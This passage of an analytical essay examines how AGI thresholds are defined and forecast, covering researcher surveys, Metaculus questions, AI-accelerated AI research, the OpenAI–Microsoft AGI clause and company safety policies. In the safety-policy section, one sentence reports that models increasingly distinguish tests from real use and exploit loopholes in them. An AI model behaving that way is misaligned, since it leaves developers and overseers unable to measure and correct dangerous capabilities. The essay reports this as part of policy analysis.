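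The need for reliability adds to the gap. Margondai and colleagues cite Toby Ord, who analyzed METR's data and found that the tasks an AI completes 80 percent of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. That is a difference of about two doublings, so if task length doubles every 4 to 7 months, an AI would reach a given length at 80 percent reliability about 8 to 14 months after reaching it at 50 percent. Unsupervised work needs much higher reliability than 80 percent.

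Some of the human advantages in the review disappeared almost at once. It describes the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a durable advantage because the best systems scored under 5 percent when the test came out in 2025, but Astra scored 95 percent two months after the review. Lists of what AI can't do have a poor record, which is a good reason not to treat any weakness as permanent.

Even so, expert ability in long, open-ended work may need something that ordinary ability doesn't. Training on text written by educated people can bring a model to about their level. To train a model to be a better head teacher than any now working, developers would need a way to recognise better decisions without being able to look them up. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and think that AI's progress could stall without feedback that still works above the human level. They also describe an "abstraction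 barrier", meaning that AI systems may be poor at forming new concepts from raw data because they learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed.

Mathematics is the best evidence against a barrier at the expert level, since AI has proved things that no mathematician could. But a computer can check a proof no matter how clever its author is, so the evaluation problem largely doesn't arise in mathematics. Progress there therefore doesn't show how quickly AI will surpass the best head teachers, whose work is harder to evaluate.

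Grace made the weakest-skill argument and also expected AI to cross the human range slowly. Both can be true, because AI's other skills can be far ahead when its weakest one reaches an ordinary human level, and that last skill can still take a long time to become excellent. If it takes decades, as chess did, the highest thresholds are far away even for an AI that is superhuman at nearly everything.

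### When AI does AI research

Every estimate so far treats the rate of progress as fixed. If AI systems can do AI research, they could raise the rate, and better systems could then raise it again.

AI may have started to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI abilities are improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably causes most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

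The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the estimate to revise its own predictions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration and concluded that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, because research also needs computers for experiments.

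The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to a speed-up that large by November 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. Forecasts that change this much within a year deserve some caution, but the latest change followed new evidence about actual research.

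Feedback would shorten the longest gaps most. Suppose the weakest skill starts out improving by one SD a year and the rate doubles every year. The time from the median person to the average educated person barely changes, from 7 months with a constant rate to 6. The time from the median to the 99th percentile falls from 28 months to 17, and the time from the median to the best person in a million falls from 57 months to 25.

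AI research does not need every skill. Lifland and colleagues define a "superhuman AI researcher" as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A system could reach that point while still being bad at negotiating or writing novels. Much AI research is also easy to check, since a training run ends in a score. AI could therefore become an expert researcher, and start speeding up everything else, well before it matches an educated person at all tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

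Researchers need to judge which experiments are worth running and remember for months why earlier ones failed. An AI with poor long-term memory might manage this with good notes, or it might still need people for the most important parts.

Other things would also slow progress. Genewein and colleagues expect automated researchers to spend time waiting for experiments, and factories need time to build better chips. Ideas also get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They think the feedback could die out, accelerate explosively or do anything in between.

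By their figures, doubling the pace of software progress would make effective compute grow about 45 percent faster, because hardware and spending would not speed up with it. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently programs use it. Each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and programs become about 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 11-fold (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). If AI researchers doubled the pace of software progress, programs would become 9 times as efficient each year and effective compute would grow about 34-fold, which would take 17 months on the old trend.

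Feedback also speeds up progress on the weakest skill only if AI researchers can work on that skill. Continual learning looks like such a skill, because it is about how to build and train models. Learning to run a school is harder for them to work on, because someone has to run schools for years to find out what worked.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful missing evidence would come from testing how well educated adults and each new AI model learn a job over several weeks, given the same instruction. If the AI scores rose a little with every release, forecasters could use the table's arithmetic to estimate a date. If they jumped from far below people's scores to far above them, the higher thresholds would probably be close. If two or three more generations stayed near the bottom, the case for a long wait would be much stronger, even if those models did very well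 at mathematics.

The step from skilled to expert may be slower in professional work that is hard to check. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals from 44 occupations compared AI work with that of experienced colleagues without knowing which was which. According to Margondai and colleagues, they rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the tasks. Going from there to beating the best professionals nine times in ten could take one to two years, as on science questions, or much longer.

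Comparisons with different time limits would help in the same way. In the research comparison published in 2025, people overtook AI at a time limit somewhere between 2 and 32 hours. If that point moves out to weeks and then months at a steady pace, long work is another skill that AI is steadily improving at. If it stops at a few days, that would suggest that long projects need something current methods don't supply.

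The most important test of the feedback argument is whether the pace of progress keeps rising after the first doubling. If METR repeated its assessment a year later and found progress at four times the old rate, that would support compounding, while a result still near twice the old rate would suggest a one-off gain. If the speed-up stayed within programming and mathematics, however, automated research would be widening the gap between AI's best and worst skills, and the highest "all tasks" thresholds might come no sooner.

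## How much do forecasts and decisions depend on the threshold?

The choice of threshold can move a forecast of AGI by a few months or by several decades. In the 2023 round of the largest survey of AI researchers, the median answers to two similar-sounding questions were 69 years apart. But forecasters who share a threshold also disagree by years, and one of the earliest forecasts is now for the highest threshold. Decisions depend on the threshold too, because a government planning for job losses has to watch different AI abilities than a company worried about biological weapons does.

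### Surveys of researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, made up mostly of AI researchers, when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. They defined this as a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance.

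Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon afterwards a machine would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of this happening within two years and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. So the typical respondent expected progress from ordinary to far-beyond-expert performance to take more than two years but probably less than 30.

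Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but set a much harder threshold. In their surveys, it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom required machines only to perform as well as humans in most professions, and not to be cheaper. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 date and an AI Impacts date are therefore forecasts for different thresholds.

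The AI Impacts surveys also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Respondents | 50 percent chance of machines beating workers at every task | 50 percent chance that every occupation could be automated | Gap |
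|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap makes little sense if respondents took the words literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for businesses to deploy the machines before full automation, but both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

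The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before asking about full automation, the surveyors asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and about a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured that last job will probably give a late date, while someone who reads "every task" without that preparation may picture typical tasks and forget the awkward ones. If so, many respondents were not forecasting AI's weakest skill, although the wording makes the date depend on it.

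Smaller changes, such as how a survey frames its question, also matter. Surveyors can ask for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50 percent, or they can name a year and ask for the chance of AGI by then. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The gap between matching a random person and matching a random educated person may be only about seven months, which is too small for a survey this sensitive to wording to detect.

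### Two thresholds from one forecaster

Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI." Minimal AGI can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, which is the definition he gave Patel. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including the feats of a great physicist or composer. In late 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI some years later.

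With two names, Legg can say that AI has reached the bottom of the human range without implying that it has reached the top. Skilled adults and ordinary experts fall in the wide gap between them. An AI could stay in that gap for several years and do a large share of the world's office work without changing category.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many volunteers, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. Each question lists four tests that a single system must pass.

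The weakly general tests are meant to be easy for "a typical college-educated human", so this question comes closest to a forecast for the random educated person. The system has to:

- do well enough in a Turing test to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest whose silver medal nobody ever won
- get at least 90 percent on sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
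- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

Barnett's (2020) general question only requires that "at least some humans" can do each task, as Manifold's copy words it. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and uses judges who try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90 percent on MMLU with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of hard programming problems on the first attempt. The MMLU criterion alone rules out every human, because it requires roughly the score that experts reach in their own subjects, but across 57 subjects.

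In October 2025 the median forecast was August 2027 for the weakly general question and October 2033 for the general one. This six-year gap reflects both cognitive ability and robotics. A system could match the best experts at every cognitive task and still fail the general question because no robot could assemble the car. It could also pass every test and still be a poor employee, because, as Longterm Wiki points out, the tests don't measure whether a system can act independently enough to replace a worker.

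By late 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. That was three and a half years earlier than the October 2025 median, although the question's criteria had not changed.

The rules of the weakly general question can delay the date for reasons unrelated to ability. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. A language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly exceeded that limit, so it could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. Somebody also has to run all four tests on one system and publish the results, so forecasters who understand the rules are partly predicting whether anyone will do that.

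### Forecasts for the top of the human range

The newest forecasts for a high threshold come from the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. They say such systems could automate all white-collar work. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

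They have better support for their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, which they expect in 2027. Several simple methods, such as extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods don't account for AI speeding up its own development after that point, so they are of little use for forecasting TED-AI. For that, the group used its larger model, which had badly underestimated the current speed-up, and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of it. This is a reasonable correction, but the remaining runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and said that the modelling might contain errors.

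Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about words

The table lists thresholds roughly from lowest to highest, but the dates don't get consistently later. They would if definitions explained most of the disagreement.

| Threshold | Who made the forecast, and when | Even odds by |
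|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Four tests easy for a college-educated person | Metaculus, October 2025 | August 2027 |
| The cognitive things people can typically do | Legg, late 2025 | 2028 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | 2047 |
| Four tests that some humans can do, including robotics | Metaculus, late 2026 | April 2030 |
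| Virtually all tasks, better than top experts | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | About the start of 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's date for the highest threshold is about 19 years earlier than the AI Impacts respondents' date for a lower one. Some of the difference comes from timing, since the survey took place in 2023 and AI has improved a lot since. The rest must come from different beliefs about AI, because the wording of the thresholds alone would make the AI Futures Project's date later. The comparison is also imperfect because "every task" includes physical tasks, which TED-AI need not be able to do.

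Forecasters using the same threshold have still differed by up to five years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" unusually precisely, as an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. In April 2025, the median date for this system was 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2033 for a group of three professional forecasters. Each was also very unsure, and Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

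Changing the threshold and keeping the forecaster made less difference. At the time, Lifland expected TED-AI only about a year after the superhuman coder.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed partly about what a superhuman coder must be able to do. Using METR's time horizon, Lifland thought it would need to handle tasks of METR's kind that take humans about 10 years of work, while Jurkovic thought about a month and a half would be enough. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long, or a little over six doublings. At their estimate of one doubling every 4.5 months, the higher threshold would add about 28 months to the forecast.

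In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to a system that can take over a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI already speeds up the company's engineers and extend that trend. So people who accept the same definition can still disagree about which measurements would show that a system meets it.

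Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still come to very different views.

Forecasts about specific, checkable results are a good test of beliefs about AI because errors can't be blamed on the definition of AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most, as were the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks people would have done well to expect what the leaders predicted for six months to take 6 to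 18 months. His own forecasts also underestimated progress. One 18-month period can't show who will be right about the next, but it is a good reason to doubt the late dates from the 2023 survey.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the argument over definitions with driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know whether the destination is Berkeley or San Jose until near the end of the trip, because the first few thousand miles are the same.

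The comparison works well for the lower thresholds. When Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought AGI was about 28 years away, the seven months between a random person and a random educated person were 2 percent of the wait. If the AI Futures Project is right that TED-AI may be about a year away, seven months is more than half the wait. Ignoring definitions was sensible in 2012, but people who ignore them now will end up arguing about whether AGI has already arrived.

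Comparing the thresholds to nearby destinations assumes that AI will reach them at about the same time. If skills whose results are hard to check take decades to perfect, AI would reach the highest threshold long after the lower ones. Progress up to the lower thresholds would be the same, but planning for the highest one would have to account for the longer wait.

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI can try describing it without that word, to see whether they disagree about AI or only about the word. Chen and colleagues and their critic Marcus might agree that a model wins academic contests and fails to learn a job over several weeks. If so, they are only arguing about whether to call it AGI. They would disagree about AI if, for example, they made different predictions about whether the next model will learn the job. The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived were mostly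 about the word, because nobody who made them said what the system had to do.

### When a contract depended on AGI

The term "AGI" had legal force for almost seven years in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft worth many billions of dollars. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The intent was that no single company should have commercial rights to a system powerful enough to count as AGI.

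The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract that depended on it. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

A profit threshold is much easier to check than a comparison with people, but it measures earnings rather than ability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and this did not make its search engine AGI. A system that could do every job but that OpenAI gave away would not have met the definition.

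The next version put people back in charge of the decision. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
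- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so the panel would have faced pressure from both sides over a definition that named no reference person. A verdict in September 2026 would have ended Microsoft's research rights more than four years early. By then, the clause had also largely lost its original purpose, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models, including those built after AGI, until 2032.

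In April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with dates. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI's payments run until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets that phrase to mean the clause has ended.

The change made declaring AGI much less consequential. A year before the Astra launch, discussing a declaration with a reporter could have started a legal dispute. When a reporter asked Brockman at the launch whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

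### How laws and safety policies avoid the word

People who write rules about AI have mostly avoided the problem by leaving AGI out of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, covers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. That definition doesn't compare systems with people, so it can include a system that is worse than people at everything it does.

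The European Union's AI Act also regulates general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A regulator can check this figure in a company's records, without recruiting anyone to take a test. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing.

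Company safety policies name particular capabilities instead. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Many of the policies make "if-then" commitments, under which the company will add certain protections before releasing a model that has a particular dangerous capability. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

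These policies avoid the term AGI, but they still describe thresholds by reference to particular kinds of people. OpenAI's 2025 policy had one level for models that help a novice with a basic technical background make a known biological threat, and a higher level for models that help an expert make a new kind. For research, the test was whether the model was as useful to each of the company's researchers as a strong mid-career engineer working as an assistant. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to models that could help people with an undergraduate science degree make weapons, and to models that could completely take over the work of an entry-level researcher.

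So the educated person appears in safety policy as someone who might use the AI to do harm. The companies measure how much the AI adds to what that person could already do, regardless of whether the AI is smarter than the person.

A rule is clearer when it names a capability, but that capability can still be hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could therefore have a dangerous ability that its developer's tests miss.

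### Which person to compare AI with, and for what purpose

For job loss, the most informative comparison is with the worker an employer would otherwise hire, at that worker's wage. An AI that only matched a random educated person with no dental training would replace no dentists, but an AI would not need to match the world's best dentist to replace ordinary ones.

An "all tasks" rule is also too strict for this purpose. Suppose ten people in an insurance office each spend 90 percent of their time processing claims, which an AI does as well as they do, and 10 percent calming angry customers, which it does badly. The work left for people amounts to one full-time job, so the company might keep only one or two of the ten, unless cheaper processing brought in so many more claims that it needed the others. The office could lose most of its jobs to an AI that was still far from meeting the "all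 tasks" rule.

Sarma and colleagues suggest tying policies for workers to changes in the labour market, such as falling employment in an occupation or rising productivity. That evidence is better than any benchmark, but it comes after people have lost their jobs. Comparing AI with the median worker in a few large occupations, task by task, would give some warning.

For dangerous capabilities, it is often best to compare people who have the AI with people who don't. Researchers could give 200 science graduates a difficult but harmless laboratory task and let half of them use a model. If 10 percent succeed without it and 30 percent succeed with it, the model has tripled the share of graduates who can do the task. A threshold set at expert-level performance could miss this effect, because a model can help people with steps it can't carry out itself.

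Comparing AI with the top expert in a field is more informative when the danger comes from an ability no human has yet, or when the AI acts by itself. Most defences are designed for attackers no better than the best humans, so a system that finds software flaws faster than the best security researchers changes the balance between attack and defence. AI reached this level before anyone showed that it could match an ordinary person at everything, so a government that waited for AGI before acting on cyberattacks would have acted too late.

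For automated research, the comparison has to be with the AI company's own staff, who already include some of the best researchers in the world. A system that matched a random educated person at research would add almost nothing. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's definition of a superhuman AI researcher applies the same kind of test to all of research.

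These definitions need no list of tasks and no human baseline, and they count only the abilities that the work requires. But no company will run the experiment, so outsiders would have to rely on what its managers say they would choose. AI can also speed up progress before it meets these thresholds, and it already seems to be doing so with human researchers still in place. Sarma and colleagues suggest earlier triggers: planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI can complete, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

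Companies could count both of these without deciding what AGI means. Getting them to publish the figures is harder, because a company that reports rapid automation may invite regulation and help its competitors. Sarma and colleagues think the industry may have to agree on common measurements first.

For public understanding, a random adult in a named country is the most useful person to compare AI with, because people have a fair idea of what ordinary adults can do, whereas few know how a chemist at the 90th percentile differs from one at the 50th. In rich countries, it makes little difference whether the comparison is with a random adult or one who finished secondary school, since most adults there finished it.

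A single comparison with this person still misleads, because "as good as the average adult" makes people think of someone equally ordinary at everything. A better public statement would describe both the strongest and the weakest abilities of AI systems. For late 2026, it might be that the strongest AI systems know more science than almost any adult, can program better than most professionals, and have not shown that they can learn a job over several weeks as well as an ordinary new employee. The statement could also include a date, so that readers can tell when it is out of date.
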